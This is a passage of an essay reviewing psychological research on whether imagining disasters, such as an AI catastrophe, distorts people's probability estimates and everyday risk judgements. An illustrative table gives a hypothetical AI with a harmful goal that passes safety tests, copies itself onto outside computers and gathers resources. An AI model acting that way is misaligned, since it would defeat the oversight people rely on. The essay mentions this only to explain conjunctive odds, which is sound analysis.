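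However, the experiment doesn't show that negative thinking made the outcome seem worse, because it had no group that thought about something neutral and nobody rated the outcome beforehand. Hirsch and her colleagues did ask three times during the six minutes how concerned people were. Concern stayed at about 88% among those thinking about bad outcomes and fell from 72% to 50% among those thinking about good ones. Positive thinking may therefore have caused most of the difference between the groups.

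Hirsch and her colleagues suggest that the probability ratings were hard to change because people had already gone over their main worry so many times. If so, imagining a disaster has most of its effect early. An experiment with people who had worked on AI safety for ten years might find no effect, even if imagining disasters had raised their estimates in their first year.

A more recent experiment tested hopes instead of fears. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) asked 187 students to list personal goals. One group of 46 vividly imagined achieving their main goals, three times for each goal, while another group searched for rotated letters on a screen. Immediately afterwards, those who had imagined success did not think it any more likely. Ten minutes later, they rated its likelihood 0.31 points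 lower than the letter searchers did, on a scale from 0 to 6.

This apparent fall probably comes from a statistical adjustment. Anderson and her colleagues adjusted the likelihood ratings for how emotional the students had found their task, and imagining success was far more emotional than looking for letters. Students who reported more emotion also tended to think success more likely. The two groups' emotion ratings differed by 3.47 points, and each point went with a likelihood rating 0.08 higher, so the adjustment accounts for about 0.28 of the 0.31-point fall. Without it, the two groups' likelihood ratings would have been about equal. The study still didn't find the expected rise, though the students already thought their goals quite likely, and the exercise didn't make success any more vivid to them.

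Psychologists have often found the general effect again with new materials. For example, a 2015 study of repeated imagining had results consistent with Szpunar and Schacter's. But the experiments of the 1970s and 1980s seem to have had few close repeats, and none as large as the project that failed to reproduce the result about the film star's kiss. Those early experiments were small, and journals rarely published studies that found no effect, so the true effect is probably weaker than the first reports suggest.

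### Why detailed stories persuade

Derek Koehler, who reviewed the early experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), thought that imagining an event makes people more confident it will happen because they have to treat it as true for a while. During that time they look for evidence that fits and pay less attention to the alternatives. For example, someone writing a story in which an AI escapes from a company's computers has to work out how it could escape. After a month the writer may know twenty ways out but few of the reasons they might fail, because the writer didn't need those for the story.

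Rivadulla-Duró thinks that the part of memory that links things together treats mental images much like real sights. In the paper's example, a neighbour often dug his garden at night, and Rivadulla-Duró's partner suggested imagining that the neighbour was burying a corpse. After picturing this several times, Rivadulla-Duró felt uneasy about him and preferred to ask other neighbours for a missing ingredient, despite having no evidence against him.

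A story can also hide how unlikely its ending is. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance that the story has come true so far |
|---|---|
| A company trains an AI with a harmful goal | 70% |
| The AI passes the company's safety tests | 49% |
| It copies itself onto outside computers | 34% |
| It gains enough money and machines to do great harm | 24% |
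| Nobody stops it in time | 17% |

A reader who finds every step likely may think the ending is likely too, but the odds are about five to one against it.

But the 17% covers only this particular story, and a catastrophe could come about in other ways. Sceptics can also make a story look too unlikely by dividing it into more steps. If they split each of the five 70% steps in two, each half should have a chance of about 84%, which leaves the total at 17%. If they put 70% on all ten halves instead, the total falls to about 3%.

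Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a broader explanation in 1994, called *support theory*. They argued that people judge an event's probability from how it is described, so it seems more likely when the description lists the ways it could happen. In one of their studies, people estimated a 58% chance that an American's death was due to natural causes. Other people estimated the chances separately for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%), which add up to 73%.

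In the theory, the judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s stands for support, meaning how strong the evidence for each description seems. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 for someone and "no catastrophe" has 8. That person would put the risk at 2 / 10, or 20%. If the first description became "an AI takeover, an engineered plague or an accidental war", the three parts might have supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, for a total of 3.5. The estimate would then rise to 3.5 / 11.5, or about 30%, without any new evidence.

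A higher estimate can be more accurate. More than 90% of American deaths were from natural causes, so the people who considered the causes separately were closer to the true figure. This supports the defenders of extreme scenarios, who say people underestimate dangers they haven't thought through.

Scenarios made political experts less accurate, however. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. When experts judged only whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then asked them about many more detailed scenarios, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bad feeling. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

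The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Foxes were usually better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. But a fox can probably see how almost any scenario might come true, which is a disadvantage when there are dozens to consider.

Tetlock's experts then adjusted their figures to add up to 100%, but this left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs. In an invented example of what can go wrong, an expert first gives a country a 30% chance of breaking up and a 70% chance of surviving. After considering many ways for it to break up and few ways for it to survive, the expert raises the chance of a break-up to 90% but leaves survival at 70%. Scaling these figures down to add up to 100% gives 56% and 44%, so a break-up now looks more likely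 than not.

Dark speculation could have this problem even if the underwriters were calm. They would estimate the risk of one imagined disaster at a time, and the agency would add up the results. If each estimate were slightly too high, the total could be far too high after fifty stories.

### Thinking of other outcomes

People can weaken the effect of explaining one outcome by explaining another. Psychologists had often told people to consider the opposite outcome, but Hirt and Markman found that any alternative would do if it seemed plausible, because explaining one alternative led people to think of others.

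Jing, Madore and Schacter, in *Preparing for What Might Happen*, tried something similar with events that people feared. In their first experiment, 26 students spent two minutes imagining each of several misfortunes, such as getting a bad grade in an exam, and rated how plausible it was. They then had five minutes to think of better versions, such as doing well in the exam or finding that it counted for very little. Afterwards they thought the original misfortune was less plausible and less bad.

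Each student did this in two sessions, one of which began with practice at recalling the details of a short video. After the practice, students thought of about one more alternative per misfortune, and their plausibility ratings fell by an extra half a point on a nine-point scale. A second experiment, in which 29 students chose their own misfortunes, had similar results. In earlier work by Bentz and colleagues, thinking of five alternatives had helped no more than thinking of two, perhaps because people found it hard to think of five good ones.

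Thinking of alternatives therefore seems to reduce the effect, but it isn't clear by how much. The students gave their first ratings after imagining the misfortune, so thinking of alternatives may have undone only part of the rise, or may have made them too optimistic. Jing and colleagues also had no group that waited and rated the misfortunes again without thinking of alternatives.

Students have taken plenty of exams that went well, so they can easily believe in a better result. Someone who thinks that nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI may not find any happy ending plausible, so trying to imagine one might not help. The choice of alternatives also matters. Barak imagined several disasters, which should make each seem less inevitable. But according to support theory, listing several disasters should also make it seem more likely that one of them will happen. To avoid this, he would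 need to imagine in similar detail how things could go well.

### A talk about extinction

Nobody seems to have repeated Carroll's experiment with an AI catastrophe. The closest thing is a survey at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

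People in the audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. One asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people who came, 89 gave answers that Kestin and Soares could match. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their average estimate rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people already knew about the arguments:

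| Familiarity beforehand | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The newcomers and the experts had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not catching up. They ended up more worried than the experts, and their confidence in their estimates also rose the most. This fits the idea that imagining a disaster has most of its effect early on. But there were only ten experts, and just two changed their answers.

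The survey had no control group, such as people who answered the questions before and after a talk on something else. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and their median estimate beforehand was about 50%, ten times the figure AI researchers gave in 2023. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in the result. The averages are rough, because people chose from seven ranges, and moving up by one range in the middle counted as a rise of 20 points.

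The bigger problem is that the audience heard arguments, and even a perfect control group wouldn't fix that. Carroll's students gained no evidence by imagining that Carter had won, but somebody who learns for the first time how companies train AI systems, and why they might not be able to control them, may have good reason to raise their estimate. Newcomers had the most to learn, so their estimates might have changed the most even if nobody had pictured a disaster.

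An experiment could separate the effect of imagining a disaster from the effect of the information about it by giving everyone the same facts and arguments. Half of the people, chosen at random, would read them as a plain list, and the other half as a story in which an AI kills everyone. If the second group gave a higher probability of such a disaster, the difference would be due to the story.

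## Does fear of one danger change how people judge others?

An AI safety researcher who spends a week writing about an AI that kills everyone still has to decide whether to book a flight and whether to let his child walk to school. His fear of AI could make him more afraid of flying and traffic, an effect psychologists call *affect generalisation*. It could also displace his worry about them, or make no difference.

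Critics of worst-case thinking have made opposing predictions. One reader of Schneier's blog, who compared such thinking to a virus, expected fear of one danger to spread to others. Other critics complain that talk of extinction crowds out public concern about other problems. Psychologists and sociologists have tested both predictions, though mostly with dangers other than AI.

### Sad stories and causes of death

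*Affect and the Perception of Risk* (Tversky and Johnson, 1981), a one-page paper, gives an early account of the best-known experiments on the spread of fear. People read a graphic newspaper-style story about one person's death, under the pretence of studying newspaper reporting. Later, in a questionnaire that seemed unrelated to the story, they estimated how often people die of various causes.

Reading about one leukaemia victim should not change people's estimates of how common different causes of death are, because one death is almost no evidence of how many people leukaemia kills. But readers might raise their estimate for leukaemia alone, for similar diseases such as lung and stomach cancer as well, or for every cause, including tornadoes and plane crashes. Tversky and Johnson tried to make their first two experiments sensitive enough to detect a larger effect on the cause in the story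 or on similar causes, but they found neither. Compared with people who had not read a story, readers thought that all the causes of death were about 40% more common, whatever the story had been about.

The third experiment added nonfatal misfortunes, such as divorce and bankruptcy, and estimates for those rose too. Some participants read a depressing story in which a series of bad things happened to the main character but nobody died or was in danger. Their estimates rose in almost the same way as those of people who had read about a death.

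Johnson and Tversky published the full research in 1983, with four experiments and 557 participants. They had added a story about a happy event, and its readers lowered their estimates about as much as readers of the sad stories had raised theirs.

A rise of 40% is a large effect for one short story, but it would change few decisions. The traveller who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a £50,000 medical bill would now put the chance at 1.4 in 10,000. The expected loss would rise from £5 to £7, so insurance at £20 would still be a bad buy. The researcher would have no new reason to drive instead of fly if his estimates for plane and car crashes both rose by 40%. The change could matter only if he was comparing a risk with something else, such as the pleasure of the holiday, and was already close to undecided.

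People who imagine an event usually come to think it more likely, so it is odd that a story about leukaemia raised estimates of leukaemia deaths no more than estimates of deaths from other dangers. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Carroll's students imagined a particular election result and then predicted that election, while Tversky and Johnson's readers learned about one stranger and then estimated deaths in a whole population.

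Research over the next two decades supports part of the result. Psychologists put people into good or bad moods in various ways and asked them about health hazards and other life events. People in good moods generally gave more optimistic estimates than people in bad moods. Angry people, however, tended to be optimistic, much like happy people.

The claim that a bad mood raises likelihood estimates for everything has less support. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) reported four studies in which the effect depended on the particular emotion. Sadness mainly raised estimates for sad events, and anger for events that would make people angry. If fear works the same way, a frightened AI researcher might overestimate the likelihood of plane crashes and muggings but not of divorce.

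### Mood or memory?

The depressing story that involved no danger is the best evidence that mood was responsible. It gave readers no deaths to remember, so the availability heuristic can't easily explain why they then thought deaths were more common. On the mood explanation, people who don't know a figure rely on their feelings, even when something unrelated caused them.

Psychologists distinguish between *integral affect*, a feeling about the thing a person is judging, and *incidental affect*, a feeling left over from something else. The researcher's dread is integral when he estimates the risk from AI and incidental when he books a flight an hour later. According to Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), research on the two has seldom overlapped, so psychologists know little about how they combine. Yet people who work on frightening subjects must often have both kinds of feeling.

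If fear of one danger changes how people judge others only by affecting their mood, the content of a scenario matters only because of how it makes people feel. An analyst who stayed calm could write about extinction all week and still judge road safety sensibly. A divorce or bad weather could distort judgement as much as a scenario about AI. This weakens the case against worst-case thinking in particular, although critics could still object that it is more likely than most activities to make people miserable.

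The kind of bad mood may matter too. In 2001 Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people were pessimistic about risks and angry people optimistic, apparently because anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. By this reasoning, a researcher angry with AI companies might worry less about flying than a colleague frightened of what those companies were building. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025) describes a close replication, with 780 Americans, of three of Lerner and Keltner's experiments. The predicted pattern appeared in people's overall optimism, and for good or ambiguous events, but not for bad events, which weakens the case for applying the theory to dangers such as plane crashes.

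How people feel about a technology's risks can also affect how they judge its benefits. People who think a technology is dangerous tend to think it is not very useful, although many things are both. Efendić (2021), in *Risky therefore not beneficial*, confirmed this link for three technologies in two large studies, and found evidence that it could depend on people's mood at the time. So someone who dreads an AI takeover may also underrate what AI could do for medicine. However, telling people in these studies that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

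The main alternative to the mood explanation is that people estimate a risk by counting the cases they can recall. Their estimates would then depend on the particular danger, because remembering three heart attacks doesn't help anyone estimate the risk of a plane crash. Fear of AI would affect little besides estimates of AI risk.

Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, compared the effects of memory and mood on how 143 Americans judged eleven causes of death. For each cause, a computer chose at random whether to ask a participant for two or eight examples of people in their social circle who had died of it, and whether to show a picture meant to upset them, such as a photograph of a cancerous stomach lining. Participants then estimated how many Americans the cause killed each year and said how much public money the country should spend to save one person from it.

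People who had to look for eight examples gave higher answers to both questions, whether or not they had seen a picture. Efendić concluded that recalled cases may matter more than feelings, but thought the two were connected. Thinking of deaths seemed to make people feel worse, which in turn seemed to raise their estimates. In earlier surveys that Efendić describes, the number of deaths people could recall also predicted their estimates of death tolls better than their feelings did. For the question about money, recalled deaths and feelings were both good predictors.

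This was not a fair test, though, because the photographs barely changed how people felt. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), the average feeling was 18.5 without a picture and 17.4 with one. People already felt bad after reading the words "stomach cancer". Tversky and Johnson's stories, by contrast, had left readers much more depressed than people who read nothing.

The test of memory also has a flaw. Participants could not think of a single example 63% of the time, so many of them had no recalled deaths to count. Efendić chose the numbers two and eight partly as a hint about how many examples there might be. A participant who is asked for eight friends and relatives killed by house fires could reasonably conclude that fires kill more people than they had thought. The results may therefore reflect the hint rather than memory, and it remains plausible that fear of AI affects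 people's mood, which then changes how they judge the risks of the flight and the walk to school.

### When a higher estimate is a better one

None of these experiments shows that a bad mood makes people less accurate. Tversky and Johnson measured whether estimates went up, and a higher estimate is worse only if the original was close to the truth or above it. The guesses of Efendić's participants were often far from the truth. The table shows what would happen to their median guesses for four causes of death if a sad story raised each one by 40%.

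| Cause of death | Official US deaths in 2016 | Median guess | Guess raised by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 111,777 | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Road accident | 40,327 | 30,000 | 42,000 |
| Stomach cancer | 11,433 | 15,000 | 21,000 |
| Homicide | 19,362 | 145,000 | 203,000 |

The sad story would slightly improve the guess for heart attacks and make the guess for road accidents almost exactly right, but it would worsen the guesses for stomach cancer and homicide. Similarly, a depressing week at work could help a parent who had never thought much about traffic judge the risks of the walk to school more accurately, but it would make a parent who already overrated kidnapping judge them less accurately.

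But the improvement would be luck, because a bad mood that raises every estimate by the same proportion doesn't help people judge which dangers are bigger. Someone in the table who thinks homicide kills about fourteen times as many people as heart attacks would still think so, though heart attacks kill nearly six times as many as homicide. They would need to learn about the two causes of death to correct that mistake.

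The risk from AI has no official figure to compare with people's estimates. An experimenter could show that a frightening story raises those estimates, but this would not show that the higher estimates were wrong.

### The finite pool of worry

One fear may crowd out another because people can only worry about so much at once. This idea is usually called the *finite pool of worry*. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why people's concern about the environment rises and falls. In a study of farmers in Argentina, those who became more worried about the climate became less worried about politics.

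Tests of the idea have measured different things, including people's estimates of a danger, their worry about it and the priority they think it should get. Someone can know that road accidents kill tens of thousands of people a year without worrying about them. They can also worry about flying but think the government should spend its money on roads. A new crisis could change this person's priorities without changing their feelings or their estimate of the death toll.

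The COVID pandemic let researchers test whether worry about a new threat reduces worry about an old one. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. If worry is finite, the same people should have taken climate change less seriously the second time.

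The people surveyed hardly changed their minds about how serious climate change was. Evensen and colleagues asked four questions about this, and the average answers to three of them showed no significant change. Only the threat to "you and your family" seemed less serious, by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. People also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked whether COVID or climate change was the bigger threat to the UK's future, 43% chose COVID and 42% chose climate change. For the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID.

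People did talk less about climate change during the pandemic, even though they still believed it was serious. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. Matthew Sisco and colleagues compared several countries and reached a similar conclusion. They suggested that people have a finite pool of attention, but not necessarily a finite pool of worry.

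The British survey has some weaknesses. A third of the people who answered in 2019 did not answer in 2020. The questions were about beliefs, so people could have thought climate change as serious as ever while feeling less troubled by it. Between the two surveys there were also school strikes over the climate, huge wildfires in Australia and a new British law on carbon emissions, which could have raised concern while the virus lowered it. However, Evensen and colleagues found no link between hearing about such events and a change in how serious people thought the problem was.

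Results from other countries are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, list studies in which concern about climate change fell a little in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. They also cite British and American research suggesting that concern fell during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. Perhaps climate change was a newer worry then and easier to displace. Evensen and colleagues think it may since have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worries.

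The strongest recent evidence for crowding out comes from Nanjing, China. In *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared a survey of 508 residents in 2018 and 2019 with one of 500 residents in the second half of 2022. People surveyed during the pandemic rated smog as a smaller risk to their health, and the difference was statistically significant. They were also more willing to accept every level of pollution the survey asked about.

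People may have lowered their estimates for a good reason, because lockdowns had closed factories and emptied roads, and the air really was cleaner. Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out by calculating how much pollution each person breathed in, based on air quality, hours spent outdoors and body weight. People who breathed in more did not see a greater risk, so the team concluded that cleaner air did not explain the fall. But the air had improved for everybody in the city at once, and comparing residents who spent more or less time outdoors can't show whether all of them had noticed the change.

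The two surveys also had different respondents, and the first was done face to face while the second was online. People may express more or less worry to an interviewer than they would online, and Liu and colleagues accept that this limits what they can conclude about causes.

They found a similar shift in the World Risk Poll, which asks people around the world to name the greatest risk to their safety in daily life. Between 2019 and 2021, the share who named a health-related risk rose from 14.7% to 19.6%, while the share who named pollution fell from 0.62% to 0.38%. Each person could give only one answer, so a larger share for health meant a smaller share for other risks. Somebody who switched from pollution to COVID might have been as worried about pollution as before. The poll shows that people's priorities changed, which was sensible during a pandemic.

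The Nanjing surveys also suggest that fear spread. Symptoms that people blamed on pollution, such as a cough or a tight chest, were associated with more stress during the pandemic than before it. So the pandemic may have made people think less about smog but worry more about their own bodies. A study that asked only about smog, or only about symptoms, would have supported just one of the two theories.

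Evidence from Ukraine suggests that fear of one danger spreads to others. Błaszczyk and Dyczek used a telephone survey of 2,014 adults from September and October 2023, more than a year and a half after the full-scale Russian invasion. People rated from 0 to 10 how much the war had changed their lives, and said how worried they were that bad weather linked to climate change would affect them personally in the next three years.

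| How far the war had changed their lives | People | Highly worried about climate-related weather |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 444 | 44% |
| 6 to 9 | 518 | 40% |
| 10 ("completely") | 1,052 | 56% |

Błaszczyk and Dyczek adjusted for age, sex, region, and whether people lived in a town or the countryside. After that adjustment, the odds of being highly worried, rather than slightly worried or not worried at all, were 2.35 times as high in the bottom row as in the top row. If people had only a limited amount of worry, those whose lives the war had changed most should have worried least about the weather.

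This doesn't prove that the war made them worry about the climate. Nobody had asked them before the invasion, and an anxious person might have given high answers to both questions in peacetime. Some people also choose the end of any scale, which would explain why those who answered 10 stood out while those who answered 6 to 9 were no more worried than the least affected. Błaszczyk and Dyczek prefer the explanation that only a severe shock destroys people's general sense of safety. They also admit that people may not have separated climate change from the war's damage to the environment. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam had flooded a large area only a few months earlier.

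The finite pool therefore describes what people talk about and rank first better than it describes what they think is dangerous. Gowers's move from climate change to AI as his "anxiety of choice" could be a change in what he talks about or ranks first. He might post less about the climate than he used to and still consider it just as serious.

### Do warnings of an AI catastrophe distract from present harms?

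The best-known claim about crowding out in AI is that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

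Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings have this effect on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

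The headlines about catastrophe frightened people a little, raising ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If people had only a limited amount of worry about AI, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who had read about catastrophe, compared with people who had read nothing.

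| Rating of AI's present harms | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second (3,000) | Third (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four results would look significant by chance alone, so they adjusted for this. Only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant after the adjustment. It suggests that fear spread slightly from one kind of harm to another, but the smaller rise in the third experiment could have been chance.

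The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. People who had read about extinction seemed to think that bias or job losses would matter less, perhaps because almost anything looks minor next to the end of the world. They did not think these harms were less likely. The fall did not appear again in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every harm on the list instead of only one of each kind. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is a small distraction even if it is real.

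Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The qualifier is apt, because the experiments do not rule out other kinds of distraction.

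Most of the critics were worried about politicians, funders and researchers, who have fixed amounts of time and money. A minister who cares about both extinction and biased hiring software may only have time for a meeting on one of them. At the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one dealt with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. Catastrophe seems to have crowded out other concerns there, although an international summit is a natural place to discuss global dangers. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks.

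The experiments also leave out many of the people whom AI may harm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that talk of extinction suits wealthy parties in rich countries and can hide suffering in poorer ones. It gives disinformation in Kenya as an example of existing harm. Whatever the headlines said, American and British readers could remain just as concerned about bias in their own countries and never think about Kenya.

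The results reassure the AI researcher only that fear of extinction need not make him indifferent to the ordinary harms of AI. The ratings in the table all concern AI, so they don't show whether he would misjudge the danger of a flight. He has also spent years writing frightening stories, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines and Tversky and Johnson's read a story or two. The effects of such brief reading may be a poor guide to his case, because the dread could build up with practice or wear off. The people surveyed in Britain, Nanjing and Ukraine had lived with a threat for months, but unlike his imagined one, it was real and had shut their schools or destroyed their homes.

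## What habitual worst-case thinking does to everyday judgement

Psychologists have learned most about the long-term habit of imagining disasters from people who do it without being paid, because they can't stop worrying.

### One "what if" after another

Clinicians call the habit *catastrophising*, which means repeatedly moving from a worry to worse and worse imagined outcomes. The psychotherapist Albert Ellis coined the term. Pike, Serfaty and Robinson (2021), in *The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire*, point out that it covers two beliefs, which often occur together. One is that a disaster, such as the death of a partner, is much more likely than it really is. The other is that an ordinary setback, such as a social rejection, would be a disaster. The traveller who worried about a medical bill could make both mistakes, overestimating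 the odds of a bill and its size.

Suppose a teenager is half an hour late home. Her parent wonders whether she missed the bus, then whether she accepted a lift from a stranger, then whether he has taken her phone. Each question builds on the last, and none of them leads the parent to do anything, such as ringing the friend she was visiting. According to Petrini and Arendt-Nielsen (2020), in *Understanding Pain Catastrophizing*, worry is an attempt to solve a problem, but catastrophising leads to a worse scenario instead of a solution. They also report that anxious people often think the habit is useful, believing that somebody who is prepared for the worst is prepared for anything, a belief many planners would share.

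The psychologists Michael Vasey and Thomas Borkovec turned the process into an interview in which people follow a worry from one bad outcome to the next and say how likely each step is. Chronic worriers produced more steps than other people, and their steps were more catastrophic. Pike and colleagues warn that the interviewer knows who is anxious, and that people may invent further steps because the interviewer seems to want them.

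An AI researcher who writes a scenario also asks "what if" many times. Therapists usually judge such questions by whether they lead to something the person can do. *Internet-Administered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Common Mental Health Difficulties in Parents*, which describes a treatment for parents of children who have had cancer, gives examples of productive and less helpful worries. Worrying about infection can be productive, because the parents can keep the child away from people who are ill, but worrying that the cancer may return one day is less helpful, because they can't solve that problem now. The researcher's worry is hard to classify, because nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI but his job is to look for a way.

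### The feared thing or everything?

If habitual fear makes people overrate every danger, the researcher will probably misjudge the risks of the flight and the walk to school. But he may judge both as well as his neighbour does if fear distorts only how people judge the danger they fear.

Hengen and Alpers (2019), in *What's the Risk?*, asked 630 people, mostly recruited through German-speaking universities, how much they feared spiders and snakes, how much they worried in general, and how likely they thought various bad outcomes were. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link.

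| | Would panic on meeting a spider | Would panic on meeting a snake | A spider or snake would harm them | Everyday troubles would end badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of spiders | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Fear of snakes | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Tendency to worry | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Each fear was most closely linked to estimates about the thing feared, and general worry to catastrophising about everyday life. But all the other links were positive too, so people who feared spiders, for example, also tended to expect everyday troubles to end badly.

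Most of that last link seems to come from general worry. People who fear spiders are more likely than others to be worriers, and worriers expect many things to go wrong. Fear of spiders could explain about 7% of the differences in how badly people expected everyday troubles to end, but it added only 2% once Hengen and Alpers had allowed for worry and optimism. Worry alone explained 26%.

Hengen and Alpers call the higher ratings overestimates, although they had no true figures to compare them with. Someone terrified of spiders who says she would probably panic if she met one is probably right. The ratings of physical harm are better evidence of misjudgement. People who feared spiders gave higher ratings for harm than other people did, but they didn't expect to meet spiders any more often.

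Several studies of patients suggest that fearing one kind of event does not bias judgement about other kinds. In *Probability ratings in claustrophobic patients and normal controls* (2000), Öst and Csatlos compared 49 people with claustrophobia to 49 others of the same age and sex. The patients gave higher probabilities to the events that claustrophobic people fear, but not to other bad events. In *Probability and cost estimates for social and physical outcomes in Social Phobia* (2004), 23 people with a severe fear of social situations overrated social mishaps but not physical ones.

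White, McManus and Ehlers (2008), in *An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability*, found much the same in 43 patients at a London clinic who had been through serious accidents, assaults or torture. On average, these patients rated their chance of suffering the same type of trauma again in the near future at 37 out of 100, and a different type at 30. Patients with other anxiety disorders gave 24 for traumas of any type. But the traumatised patients were no more likely than healthy people to expect a friend's death, a famine abroad or getting caught in the rain.

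An earlier study found that people in the first month after a trauma overrated many kinds of danger. White and colleagues suggest that fear may spread widely at first and narrow as people adjust. If fear of AI follows the same pattern, a researcher might misjudge everyday risks most in the weeks after first becoming convinced that catastrophe is likely. This deserves little weight, because the two studies tested different people and White and colleagues call their explanation preliminary.

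People who are afraid of flying don't fit the pattern. Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock (2016), in *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia*, expected them to resemble the claustrophobic patients, and used almost the same questionnaire. These were the average probabilities people gave:

| Kind of event | 55 calm flyers | 60 frightened flyers |
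|---|---|---|
| Bad events on a flight, such as a collision after take-off | 13.1% | 42.5% |
| Other bad events, such as a house fire started by lightning | 10.8% | 20.6% |
| Good events, such as finding a $100 note | 6.7% | 9.9% |

The frightened flyers rated bad events unrelated to aircraft as nearly twice as likely as the calm flyers did. Some of them may simply have preferred larger numbers, since they also gave higher estimates for good events, though that difference could be due to chance. Even the calm flyers greatly overestimated the likelihood of events like a collision.

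Depression may explain why the studies of the two phobias found different results. It often accompanies phobias, and Mavromoustakos and colleagues didn't measure it. In the claustrophobia study, people with more symptoms of depression rated bad events in general as more likely, even though the patients as a group did not.

Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*, found a strong link of this kind among 228 students in Turkey. The students estimated how likely twelve varied misfortunes were, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with symptoms of depression and 0.52 with symptoms of anxiety. Students who thought one misfortune likely tended to think the others likely too. These correlations are probably too high, because Booth and colleagues chose the twelve misfortunes from 86 partly for how closely the answers were related to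 each other and to symptoms.

So the researcher's everyday judgement may depend less on how much he fears AI than on whether he is generally anxious or depressed. Someone with a single intense fear could still give sensible odds for a plane crash, while a colleague who worried about everything would not. None of these studies shows what causes what, though. Years of imagining extinction could turn a calm person into a worrier, or worriers could be more likely to take up the subject.

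### How many worries come true

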